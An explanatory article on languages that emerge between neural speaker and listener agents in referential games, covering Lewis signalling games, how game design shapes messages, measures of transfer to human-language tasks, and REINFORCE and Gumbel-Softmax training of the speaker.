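# Languages invented by neural agents in referential games, and whether they help with human-language tasks

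## The referential game and the question of transfer

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players. The speaker sees a target object, usually a picture, and sends a message about it. The listener sees the target among other objects, called distractors, and must pick it out using only the message. Both players win if the pick is right and lose if it is wrong. For about a decade, researchers have put neural networks in both roles. The networks start with symbols that mean nothing, and training for joint success gives the symbols a use. A trained speaker's messages form an emergent language, and researchers call the field emergent communication. Much of its literature calls the speaker the "sender" and the listener the "receiver".

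In their basic form, these languages are not derived from human words. Several groups have still used them to pretrain models of human language, on the theory that a network that has already learned to handle purposeful messages will then need less text in a language such as Danish or Urdu. This theory should be judged carefully, because agents can win the game with a code that has very little in common with human language.

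### Lewis's signalling game

The game comes from a philosophical puzzle. Most people would accept that words get their meanings by convention. W. V. Quine and others objected that conventions are agreements, and that nobody could have agreed on a first language without already having a language to agree in. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis replied that a convention requires only a coordination problem, where each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and not an agreement.

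The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at Luigi's or Fabio's and do not mind which. Each scores 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Both going to Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing plans alone, and so is both going to Fabio's. The choice between the two is arbitrary because they give the same scores, but once a habit has formed, each diner has reason to keep to it as long as the other does. Lewis made this arbitrariness part of his definition, so a regularity counts as a convention only if some alternative could have served in its place.

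He treated signals in the same way. In his example, retold in *Communication and Representation* (2020), Paul Revere relies on signals from the sexton of Boston's Old North Church. The two men share the aim of defeating the British, and they have the same view of how Revere should respond to each possible move by the enemy. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, gives the general rules. Nature picks a state of the world at random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, which earns both players the same positive payoff, and any other act earns them nothing. Lewis called a pair of strategies a "signalling system" if it always produces the correct act. If both players swap the signals around in the same way, the new pair works just as well, so a signal's meaning depends entirely on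 how the two players use it.

Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation: each knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Untrained networks have no such knowledge. Skyrms describes much cruder learners in a game with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender keeps an urn of coloured balls for each state, with one colour per signal, and the receiver keeps an urn for each signal, with one colour per act. Both draw at random and, after a success, add another ball of the same colour to the urn they drew from. Mathematicians have proved that this procedure arrives at a signalling system with probability one. Reinforcement learning in neural networks also strengthens whatever led to success, but it involves vastly more states and signals and has no comparable guarantee.

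### The version with networks and images

*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, credits Lewis's game with shaping much of the field. Researchers adapted the game to images by making the "state" the identity of the target and the "act" the choice of a candidate. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used two images and a message of one symbol. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) used strings of symbols and many more distractors (images other than the target).

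1. The program draws a target image and K distractors from a collection.
2. The speaker receives the target alone and produces a message of at most L symbols, each taken from a vocabulary of V symbols.
3. The listener receives the message and all K + 1 candidate images, without any mark on the target, and picks one.
4. Both players succeed if the pick is the target, and both fail otherwise.

Nobody tells the speaker what each symbol should mean. A game with a single message per round remains "a standard benchmark for emergent communication", according to *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026).

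Referential games differ in several ways, which Denamganaï and Walker (2020) classify under a common nomenclature in *ReferentialGym*. The most important difference for what follows is whether the speaker sees the distractors. In the game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker sees them, so its message can describe how the target differs from the alternative. Havrylov and Titov hide them from the speaker, so the message has to identify the target whatever the distractors are. Some designs have no candidates, and the listener must reconstruct the target from the message.

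### Four pictures and two symbols

The rules allow many different codes, as a small example shows. The pictures are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, all equally likely. The speaker sees only the target, and the listener sees all four pictures. Each message is two symbols from the vocabulary {a, b}, so the possible messages are aa, ab, ba and bb. Here are three codes.

| Picture | Systematic code | Flipped code | Mixed code |
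|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | bb | aa |
| red square | ab | ba | bb |
| blue circle | ba | ab | ab |
| blue square | bb | aa | ba |

In the systematic code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The flipped code keeps that arrangement but swaps a and b. In the mixed code, the first symbol gives the shape, but the second does not correspond to colour alone or shape alone. A speaker and listener who share any of these three codes win every round. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four messages to four pictures, and all of them work equally well. Only 8 use one symbol for colour and the other for shape. A score of 100 percent therefore does not show whether the messages have any word-like parts.

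The speaker and listener must share a code. If the speaker used the systematic code and the listener used the flipped one, they would lose every round, which is worse than guessing, even though each message identifies its picture perfectly. A common interest in communicating also does not guarantee that communication will start, because the game has equilibria in which messages carry no information. Suppose the speaker sends aa for every picture and the listener ignores the message and guesses. They win a quarter of the time, and neither can do better by changing alone, since the listener would ignore more informative messages and would learn nothing by attending to the current ones.

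When messages are limited to one symbol, either a or b, some of the four pictures must share a message. If a means red and b means blue, the listener can narrow the four candidates to two and then has to guess, so it succeeds 50 percent of the time. No other code does better, because the listener can have only one best guess for each message, and two guesses can cover only two of the four pictures. Skyrms gives the same argument for three equally likely states and two signals, where the highest possible success rate is two thirds.

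That ceiling depends on which candidates the listener sees. If the listener sees the target and one randomly chosen distractor, the two differ in colour two times in three, and the colour code then identifies the target. The listener guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases, so success rises to 5 in 6 with the same code. If the speaker sees the distractor as well, two messages are enough for a perfect score. The players can rank the four pictures in a fixed order and let a mean "the higher of these two" and b "the lower". This code has no word for red or for square. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, raise the same worry about photographs, where agents might succeed by comparing average pixel intensity instead of naming things.

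### Chance and the number of messages

Accuracy in a referential game should be compared with chance, which is 1/(K + 1) when there are K distractors. Chance is about 17 percent with five distractors and about 0.4 percent with 255. In *XferBench*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) ran one game in which the listener had to rebuild an object with eight attributes of eight values each. The listener got the whole object right only 0.014 percent of the time, but chance was 0.000006 percent, so the messages carried some information about the object.

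The number of possible messages also matters. With V symbols and length L there are V^L messages, which is 2² = 4 in the toy case (slightly more if messages may stop early). Havrylov and Titov used 10,000 symbols and lengths up to 14, giving some 10^56 messages, far more than the roughly 74,000 images in the training set. Even one-symbol messages could work well. If the speaker spread its 10,000 symbols evenly over the images, a random distractor would share the target's symbol once in 10,000 cases, and a listener facing 127 distractors could in principle win more than 99 percent of rounds. The speaker doesn't have to use longer messages economically or build them from reusable parts. There are also too many messages to try them all, which makes the speaker hard to train.

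### Why researchers play the game

Boldt and Mortensen give two reasons for studying emergent languages. The scientific reason is that simulations let researchers vary the conditions under which a language forms, which they cannot do with human history, and so test ideas about where the features of language come from. Peters and colleagues describe this as the field's original concern and say that attention has moved more recently to communication that is useful to artificial agents.

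The practical reason for studying transfer is that language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and most languages do not have enough. Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, noted that Wikipedia covered 278 of the 7,097 languages then spoken. Boldt and Mortensen add that text from the web brings bias, toxicity and possible intellectual property violations. A referential game needs images but no captions, and a trained speaker can produce messages for as many images as are available.

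It is less obvious why the agents' messages should help with human-language tasks. Li and colleagues reason that, although the sound of a word is mostly arbitrary, communication about a real environment limits which languages are likely or possible. A network trained under the same limits might then learn patterns that also suit human language. Lazaridou and Baroni give the main reason for doubt. They argue that agents develop a code sufficient for their task, and that it is "wishful thinking" to hope for further desirable characteristics.

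Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the agents succeed at the game, whether their messages resemble human language, and whether training on those messages helps a model with human language. In the toy case, the mixed code wins as often as the systematic one, so success does not show that the messages resemble human language. Lazaridou and colleagues treated the first two questions separately in their 2016 experiments. Later work, notably by Li and colleagues and by Yao, Yu and colleagues in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022), tested the third.

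Whether an emergent language's usefulness shows that it resembles human language is more contentious. Li and colleagues expect an emergent language to help more the closer it is to human language, and Boldt and Mortensen accordingly use the size of the benefit to measure similarity. But in earlier work by Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, cited by Yao and colleagues, training on music or computer code also made networks better at modelling human language. A benefit can evidently come from quite general structure in the data, so it is weak evidence on its own that an emergent language works like a human one.

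### How researchers measure a benefit

Tests of whether the game helps with human-language tasks have two stages. In pretraining, a network learns from the game or its messages. In fine-tuning, the same network starts from its pretrained parameters and learns the human-language task, usually from a small amount of human text. Li and colleagues carried over the parameters of the speaker and listener, a method known as weight transfer. In corpus transfer, Yao and colleagues had the speaker generate a corpus of messages, then pretrained a new model on it. The basic comparison for both methods is with a network of the same design that learns the human-language task from scratch.

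Many of these tests use language modelling, the task of predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) concedes that this does not capture every aspect of mastering a language, but defends the choice because language modelling underlies translation, speech recognition and text generation, and is comparatively cheap to test. The usual score is cross-entropy. For a test text of n tokens, to which the model assigned probabilities p₁ to pₙ as they came up, it is

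H = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Cross-entropy, H, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in a text. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and lower is better. Perplexity is e^H. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, so H is 1.39 and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens at every step.

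Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so small differences in cross-entropy look larger when converted to perplexity. Boldt and Mortensen report cross-entropies of about 5.2 to 5.5 nats, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 180 to 240. A fall of 0.3 nats always cuts perplexity by 26 percent. Neither measure allows a fair comparison between models that divide the text into tokens differently.

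The common translation scores compare a system's output with a human reference translation. BLEU counts how many of the output's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference, and it penalises output that is too short. chrF compares short sequences of characters instead, so it gives partial credit for "cats" where the reference has "cat", which BLEU counts as a miss. Papers usually report both on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Li and colleagues state their main results as percentage improvements in BLEU over a baseline trained on 500 or 1,000 sentence pairs. Percentage gains need more caution than raw scores, because a system that goes from 2 points to 4 has improved by 100 percent but still translates very badly.

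## How a message is produced, read and scored

Li and colleagues designed a speaker and listener for their translation experiments, and Yao and colleagues adapted the same code for theirs. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* uses similar agents and calls the set-up about as "vanilla" as any in the literature. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of emergent-language corpora, counts 43 papers that use minor variations of the underlying game.

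A pretrained vision network called a ResNet turns each image into a feature vector, which is a list of 2,048 numbers in Li and colleagues' version and 512 in Yao and colleagues'. The agents work from this vector and never see the raw pixels. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* that pretrained features already encode which objects are present and what properties they have. The agents therefore don't have to learn, for example, how to recognize a dog in a photograph.

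### From image to message to guess

The speaker is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that keeps a running vector called a hidden state and updates it at every step. Writing s for the speaker's state and m for a symbol, one round goes as follows:

s₀ = f(target)

sₜ = GRU(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

pₜ = softmax(W(sₜ))

mₜ = a symbol drawn with probabilities pₜ

The image sets the GRU's starting state. At each step, the GRU combines its current state with the previous symbol, or with an opening marker at the first step. W is a small network that produces one number for each of the V symbols in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. The speaker stops when it draws a special end symbol or reaches the maximum length L. In Yao and colleagues' system, a photograph of an airliner in flight produces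 a string of 15 numbers that begins 2340, 2403, 2308, 320.

The listener is a second GRU with its own parameters. It starts from a state of zeros and reads the symbols in order:

r₀ = 0

rₜ = GRU(mₜ, rₜ₋₁)

Its last state, r, summarises the whole message. The listener then projects each candidate image x into the same space with a small network g, and scores it by the inverse of its squared distance from r:

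score(x) = 1 / ‖r − g(x)‖²

A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss for the round is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

P(x) = e^score(x) / (sum of e^score(c) over all candidates c)

loss = −ln P(target)

This is the same cross-entropy used to score a language model, with candidate images in place of words. Li and colleagues use one network for both f and g, so the two agents share a projection of the images. Yao and colleagues feed the feature vector directly into the speaker and use a projection only in the listener.

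Suppose there are three candidates, at squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from the listener's reading of the message.

| Candidate | Squared distance | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |

If A is the target, the loss is −ln 0.63, or about 0.46. If the target is B or C, the loss is 1.46 or 1.96 respectively. A listener that ignored the message and gave each candidate a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10 every time, so being confident in the wrong image gives a higher loss than assigning equal probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, which moves r towards the target's projection and away from those of the distractors.

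Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both trained their agents with 255 distractors, where guessing gives a loss of ln 256, or about 5.55. A score can't fall below zero, so each distractor adds at least 1 to the denominator, however distant it is. To give the target a probability of 99 percent, the listener therefore has to place it within a squared distance of about 0.1. On validation images, with 127 distractors, Li and colleagues' agents picked the target more than 99 percent of the time.

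Other scoring rules serve the same purpose. Havrylov and Titov score each image by multiplying its vector by the message vector, number by number, and adding up the products. Their loss for each distractor is max(0, 1 − target's score + distractor's score), which is zero when the target's score is at least 1 higher than the distractor's.

### How the rules shape the message

The loss rewards a message only for separating the target from the distractors the listener sees. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of distractors matters by training agents with four ways of choosing them, using photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset.

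| Distractors | Example when the target is a giraffe | Accuracy with one distractor | Accuracy with nine distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | fire hydrant | 96.9% | 80.2% |
| One each from different other categories | person surfing | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Same broad group | cow | 96.4% | 77.4% |
| Same category | another giraffe | 93.6% | 70.5% |

Adding distractors lowers accuracy because each one can be confused with the target, and distractors similar to the target lower it further. But harder distractors did not reliably produce richer messages. The agents that had to tell one giraffe from another used 56 percent of their vocabulary, while the agents with random distractors used 68 percent, although results varied considerably between runs.

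Agents that train on easy distractors may never learn to convey detail. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, agents trained with random distractors and then had to choose among 100 candidates from a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog. Accuracy fell from 73.5 to 35.4 percent under one standard training method and from 85.8 to 30.9 percent under another. Chance was 1 percent, so the messages still carried some detail, but far less than one would infer from the accuracy with random distractors.

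Distractors also affect which objects share a message. Lazaridou and colleagues compared random distractors with ones that tend to appear alongside the target in real scenes, so that a goat came with sheep and cows more often than with a bike or an eggplant. Objects that shared a message tended to be similar when distractors were random, whereas they were less alike when distractors were realistic. In the realistic game, agents had to separate sheep from goats but could reuse a message for things that seldom appeared together. Early in training on that game, they also reached up to 40 percent success just by guessing among the candidates that fitted the topic, and learning after that was slower.

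Li et al. and Yao et al., like Havrylov and Titov, hide the distractors from the speaker. This suits corpus transfer in particular, because messages about single images should not depend on comparisons that are missing from the corpus.

A message can convey only as much as its vocabulary size and maximum length allow. In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021), agents with four symbols did not send more informative messages when the number of distractors rose from two to eight. With eight or twelve symbols, extra distractors made messages more informative in some conditions. Raising the limits too far can reduce accuracy in the game. After 1,000 training steps, Yao and colleagues' agents were more accurate with 4,035 symbols than with 1,000 or 10,000, and more accurate with a maximum length of 15 than with 25.

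Agents often leave most of their allowance unused. Lazaridou and colleagues gave theirs 100 symbols, four distractors and 363 concepts to talk about.

| Maximum length | Distinct messages used | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 92.0% |
| 5 | 293 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 355 | 98.5% |

Two symbols already allow 10,000 different messages, but the agents used only 31, or about one for every twelve concepts. The code is ambiguous, but a listener that guessed whenever candidates tied would still be right about 94 percent of the time if the 31 messages covered the concepts evenly. A better code could improve accuracy only slightly, so the agents have little incentive to find one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that this weak incentive, together with the difficulty of exploring so many possible messages, explains why the agents use so few.

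Nothing in the loss makes long messages costly either. Li and colleagues found that messages usually ran to the maximum length, whatever it was.

### Rebuilding the target

Denamganaï and Walker observe that reconstructing the target amounts to identifying it when every possible object is a candidate. This makes reconstruction much harder than picking the target from a smaller set. In Boldt and Mortensen's reconstruction game, the listener almost never got all eight attributes right, but it got individual attributes right 24 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

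Reconstruction should push the speaker to convey more than identification does, and some evidence supports this. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) compared how well languages from the two kinds of game generalised across different games, and ranked the reconstruction language as more expressive. In an easy identification game, the speaker may need to convey very little. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) analyses a version in which distractors always have a different label from the target, and shows that the best possible messages then maximise information about the label. The speaker can therefore send the equivalent of "dog" for every dog without lowering its score.

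A good reconstruction can still omit details needed to tell similar inputs apart, since the loss doesn't compare the input with alternatives. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with systems in which one language model describes another's internal activity in English and a third network rebuilds that activity from the description. For one of the models, when readers of the descriptions had to identify the right conversation, they closed 58 to 74 percent of the gap between an uninformed baseline and perfect performance. When they had to pick out the true account from wrong ones that differed in only one or two claims, they closed less than 20 percent.

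### When the agents learn each other too well

High accuracy in training may not carry over to new objects. In a study by Lazaridou and colleagues, agents allowed ten symbols scored 98.5 percent on familiar concepts, 81.6 percent on unfamiliar concepts of the same kind, and 42.6 percent on objects with randomly combined properties, such as a square, red, furry, metallic thing. Chance was 20 percent.

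The fault could lie with the speaker, whose messages may not distinguish the new objects, or with the listener, which may not be able to read messages that do. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that the loss splits into two parts along these lines:

loss = information loss + co-adaptation loss

The information loss is the loss that would remain if an ideal listener read the messages. This listener would know exactly how often the speaker sends each message for each object, and would use Bayes' rule to infer the object from the message. The co-adaptation loss is the extra loss incurred because the actual listener falls short of this ideal.

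The four coloured shapes from the earlier example show the difference. If the speaker gives each picture its own message but an untrained listener assigns every picture a probability of 1/4, the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. All of it is co-adaptation loss, because an ideal listener would have zero loss. If the speaker names only the colour, even an ideal listener has to divide its probability between two pictures. The information loss is then ln 2, or 0.69, and training the listener cannot remove it.

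Rita and colleagues tested the split on a reconstruction game with a million possible objects, of which the agents saw 4,000 in training. To estimate the information loss, they froze the speaker and trained a fresh listener on its messages. The information loss soon fell to nearly zero on training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The speaker therefore produced distinct messages for new objects, but its partner failed to read them.

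Overfitting in the listener also damages the language, because the speaker learns by adapting to the listener. Rita and colleagues compared the usual procedure, in which both agents train continuously, with one that restarts the listener after every speaker update and trains it only until its performance on held-out objects stops improving. They then gave each finished language to a new listener. Accuracy on new objects, averaged over attributes, was 58 percent with the usual procedure and 95 percent with restarts. Restarting the listener so often takes a lot of computation, but ordinary safeguards against overfitting in the listener raised accuracy from 58 percent to as much as 87 percent.

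Overfitting is a much smaller problem when images are plentiful. In Rita and colleagues' identification game on ImageNet, restarting the listener raised generalisation only from 96 to 98 percent with the full training set, but from 51 to 64 percent with a hundredth of it. Li and colleagues trained on 50,000 images and Yao and colleagues on 2.8 million, so overfitting is probably not the main weakness of their languages.

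### Why discrete symbols block the gradient

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss. These rates of change form the gradient, and training moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if every step between a parameter and the loss responds smoothly to small changes.

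Once the message is fixed, a small change in the listener's parameters slightly shifts r, which slightly shifts the distances, the scores and the loss. The correct target is also available during training, so the listener can be trained with ordinary supervised learning.

The speaker affects the loss only through the symbols it sends. Suppose it always sends the symbol with the highest number, and that a has 2.0 and b has 1.5. Raising b to 1.51 changes neither the message nor the loss. The gradient is zero, and it stays at zero until b overtakes a, when the message changes and the loss jumps. So backpropagation can't move the speaker towards b, even if b would have been the better choice. Drawing the symbol at random doesn't solve the problem, because the draw still produces one whole symbol.

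The average loss over all possible messages changes smoothly with the speaker's probabilities, but calculating it exactly means adding up the loss for every message, weighted by how likely the speaker is to send it. With the 4,035 symbols and message length of 15 that Yao and colleagues used, the sum has about 10^54 terms. The losses also keep changing because, as Havrylov and Titov point out, the listener adapts to the messages while the speaker learns. Researchers therefore estimate the gradient. Some sample messages and reinforce those that succeed. Others, including Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, replace the abrupt choice of a symbol with a smooth approximation.

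## Training the speaker: reinforcement learning and Gumbel-Softmax

Training the speaker requires the gradient of the average reward over every message it might send. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates this gradient from the rewards of sampled messages. The estimates are correct on average but vary widely between samples. Gumbel-Softmax, which two groups introduced independently in 2016, replaces each symbol with a blend of symbols so that backpropagation can run from the listener's loss into the speaker. Its estimates usually vary less, but they are generally wrong on average because the finished language must use whole symbols.

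### REINFORCE

Suppose the speaker has seen a target and sends message m with probability p(m). The message earns a reward R(m), which might be 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is a sum over all possible messages:

J = Σ p(m) R(m)

Changing the speaker's parameters changes how often it sends each message, but not what a given message earns. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to those parameters, this gives

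∇J = Σ R(m) ∇p(m)

A program can't estimate this sum just by sampling messages, because the sum does not weight each message by its probability. A standard identity supplies the missing weight. The derivative of ln p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∇p(m) = p(m) ∇ln p(m), and therefore

∇J = Σ p(m) R(m) ∇ln p(m)

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R(m) ∇ln p(m) over the messages the speaker sends. The program samples a message m, observes the reward R(m) and multiplies it by ∇ln p(m), which it can calculate by backpropagation through the speaker alone. The probabilities p(m) have to change continuously with the speaker's parameters, as Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) explain in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, but the reward can jump from 0 to 1 from one message to another.

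The log probability of a message, ln p(m), is the sum of the log probabilities of its symbols. A reward therefore makes each of those symbols more likely the next time the speaker is in the same state, much as Skyrms's players add a ball to an urn after a success.

Suppose a speaker sends a single symbol, a with probability 0.7 or b with probability 0.3, and only b earns a reward, of 1. A symbol's logit is the number the speaker's network gives it before the softmax. The derivative of ln p with respect to b's logit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when the speaker sends b, and −0.3 when it sends a. Multiplying by the reward gives a gradient estimate of 0.7 in 30 percent of rounds and 0 in the rest. These estimates average 0.21, which is the true gradient, but they vary from round to round, with a variance of about 0.103.

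### Subtracting a baseline

In this example the speaker learns nothing from sending a, because the reward of 0 makes the estimate 0. But a failure is informative if the speaker usually does better. REINFORCE can use that information by subtracting a baseline B from the reward, which makes the estimate (R(m) − B) ∇ln p(m).

| Baseline | Estimate after a | Estimate after b | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
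| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.103 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

The average stays the same because the probabilities of all messages add up to 1. If a change in the parameters makes some messages more likely, it must make others less likely by the same total amount, so Σ p(m) ∇ln p(m) = Σ ∇p(m) = 0. Multiplying this sum by any constant B still gives zero.

Using the speaker's average reward, 0.3, as the baseline cuts the variance by two thirds. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true gradient, the program would need about 76 rounds with this baseline and about 230 without one. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) derives the constant that minimises the variance for a choice between two options. This constant is the average reward, weighted by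 the square of the derivative of ln p. In the example, it is (0.3 × 0.7² × 1) / (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.7, which reduces the variance to zero. With more than two symbols, a single constant usually can't eliminate the variance.

In practice, researchers tend to use a running average of recent rewards as the baseline. Havrylov and Titov also divided the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, to keep the size of the updates steady as the agents improved. Because some targets are harder to describe than others, they tried a small network that predicted a separate baseline for each image, but dropped it when it brought no significant improvement. Such a baseline is valid as long as it depends only on things the message cannot influence, so it can use the target but not the symbols the speaker has just chosen.

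### Why the estimates remain noisy

A baseline does little to help with the large number of possible messages. Suppose a speaker sends 10,000 symbols equally often and only one of them earns a reward. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate for that symbol's logit is nearly 1 in one round out of 10,000 and 0 in all the others. Reaching the same precision as before would take about a million rounds. Real games are easier, because no message is uniquely right and the listener can learn to associate the target with whatever message it receives. But with V^L possible messages, a speaker will never send most of them and will send many of the rest only once.

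Long messages also make it hard to tell which symbols helped the listener. REINFORCE applies the single reward for a 15-symbol message to every symbol in it. If the listener succeeds despite a misleading symbol, that symbol becomes more likely too. Such errors cancel out only over many rounds. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), the variance of REINFORCE's gradient estimates grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample.

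The listener adds to the problem because it keeps changing. A message that failed a thousand rounds ago may succeed now, so the program can't simply pool old and new results to get a steadier estimate. In the 2018 experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, the listener also picked a candidate at random according to the probabilities it assigned them, and both agents learned by REINFORCE from a reward of 1 or 0. A listener that gave the target a probability of 0.63 would fail in 37 percent of rounds, even if the speaker sent the same good message every time.

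A noisy early success can also make the speaker settle on a poor code. Once it sends a symbol 99 percent of the time, it tries the alternatives in only one round out of a hundred and may take a long time to discover that one of them is better. Researchers counter this with an entropy bonus, which rewards the speaker for keeping its choices varied. The entropy of the speaker's choice at one step is

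H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the vocabulary. For two symbols, H is 0 if the speaker always sends the same one and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if it sends them equally often. Training then maximises the reward plus β × H, where the researcher chooses β. Lazaridou and colleagues applied the bonus to both the speaker's symbols and the listener's picks.

Unlike a baseline, the bonus changes the speaker's objective. With β = 0.5, a speaker with one good symbol and one useless one would do best by sending the good symbol only 88 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the figure is above 99.99 percent. A small bonus therefore does little harm in a game with clear rewards, but it can matter more when two messages work almost equally well.

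### Backpropagation for the listener, REINFORCE for the speaker

Only the speaker needs REINFORCE, because backpropagation already works for the listener. The program can also use the listener's loss as a more informative signal for the speaker. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained their agents this way in a game where the speaker saw one of 1,000 inputs and the listener had to name it. They minimised the average of

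loss(m) + ({loss(m)} − B) × ln p(m)

The braces mean that the number inside is treated as a constant when calculating gradients. The first term trains the listener by ordinary backpropagation and has no effect on the speaker, because the sampled message is fixed. The second term trains the speaker by REINFORCE, with the loss in place of a reward, and the braces prevent it from changing the listener. If a message leads to a loss above the baseline, the bracket is positive, so minimizing the total makes that message less likely.

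With this hybrid, the randomness of the listener's pick no longer affects the speaker's training signal. A listener that gives the target a probability of 0.63 always produces a loss of 0.46, instead of succeeding in some rounds and failing in others. *NeLLCom-Lex*, a 2025 study of colour words, uses a similar signal within REINFORCE, rewarding the speaker with the logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the correct colour.

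Chaabouni and colleagues chose the hybrid because it converged fastest and most steadily in preliminary runs. They also averaged the gradient over 5,120 rounds before each update, which reduces its standard deviation by a factor of about 70 compared with a single round. The full training schedule was 1.28 billion rounds. The hybrid makes each round more informative, but the speaker still gets only one number per message, with no indication of which symbol to change or what to replace it with.

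### Sampling with Gumbel noise

Gumbel-Softmax gets that information by changing how the speaker draws its symbols. It adapts a trick for continuous variables. To draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a program can draw z from a standard normal distribution and calculate μ + σz. All the randomness is then in z, which does not depend on μ or σ. For a given z, a small increase in μ produces a small increase in the result, so backpropagation works.

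A discrete choice can also separate its randomness from its parameters. For each symbol i, the program draws a number uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise:

gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

The speaker then sends the symbol with the highest value of ln pᵢ + gᵢ, whose position is called the argmax. This procedure produces each symbol with exactly its intended probability. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021) note in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* that the Gumbel distribution is used to model optima and rare events, which may partly explain why it suits choosing a highest value.

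Waiting times make it easier to see why the result is exact. −ln uᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average. Dividing it by pᵢ gives the waiting time for an event that happens pᵢ times a minute on average. If each symbol has its own event, the chance that symbol i's event happens first is its share of the total rate, which is pᵢ because the rates add up to 1. The symbol with the shortest wait also has the highest ln pᵢ + gᵢ, because that sum is the negative logarithm of the wait.

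Suppose the vocabulary is {a, b, c} with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the uniform draws are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5.

| Symbol | Probability | Uniform draw | Gumbel noise | ln p + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −1.24 |

The speaker sends b, even though a is more probable, because the random draw favored b. Over many rounds, the speaker would send b 30 percent of the time.

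This does not solve the gradient problem by itself, because it still uses an argmax, whose derivative is zero wherever it is defined (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016, *The Concrete Distribution*).

### Softening the choice

Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues both replaced the argmax with a softmax. "Concrete" is Maddison and colleagues' name for the resulting distribution, and some papers on emergent communication use it instead of Gumbel-Softmax. The weight on symbol i is

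yᵢ = e^((ln pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σ e^((ln pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and τ, the temperature, is a positive number that controls how sharp the choice is. With the same draws as before, the weights are:

| Temperature | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

The temperature does not change the ranking of the symbols, but a high temperature spreads the weight almost evenly among them and a low one puts nearly all of it on the top-ranked symbol. As the temperature approaches zero, the blend approaches the single symbol that argmax would choose.

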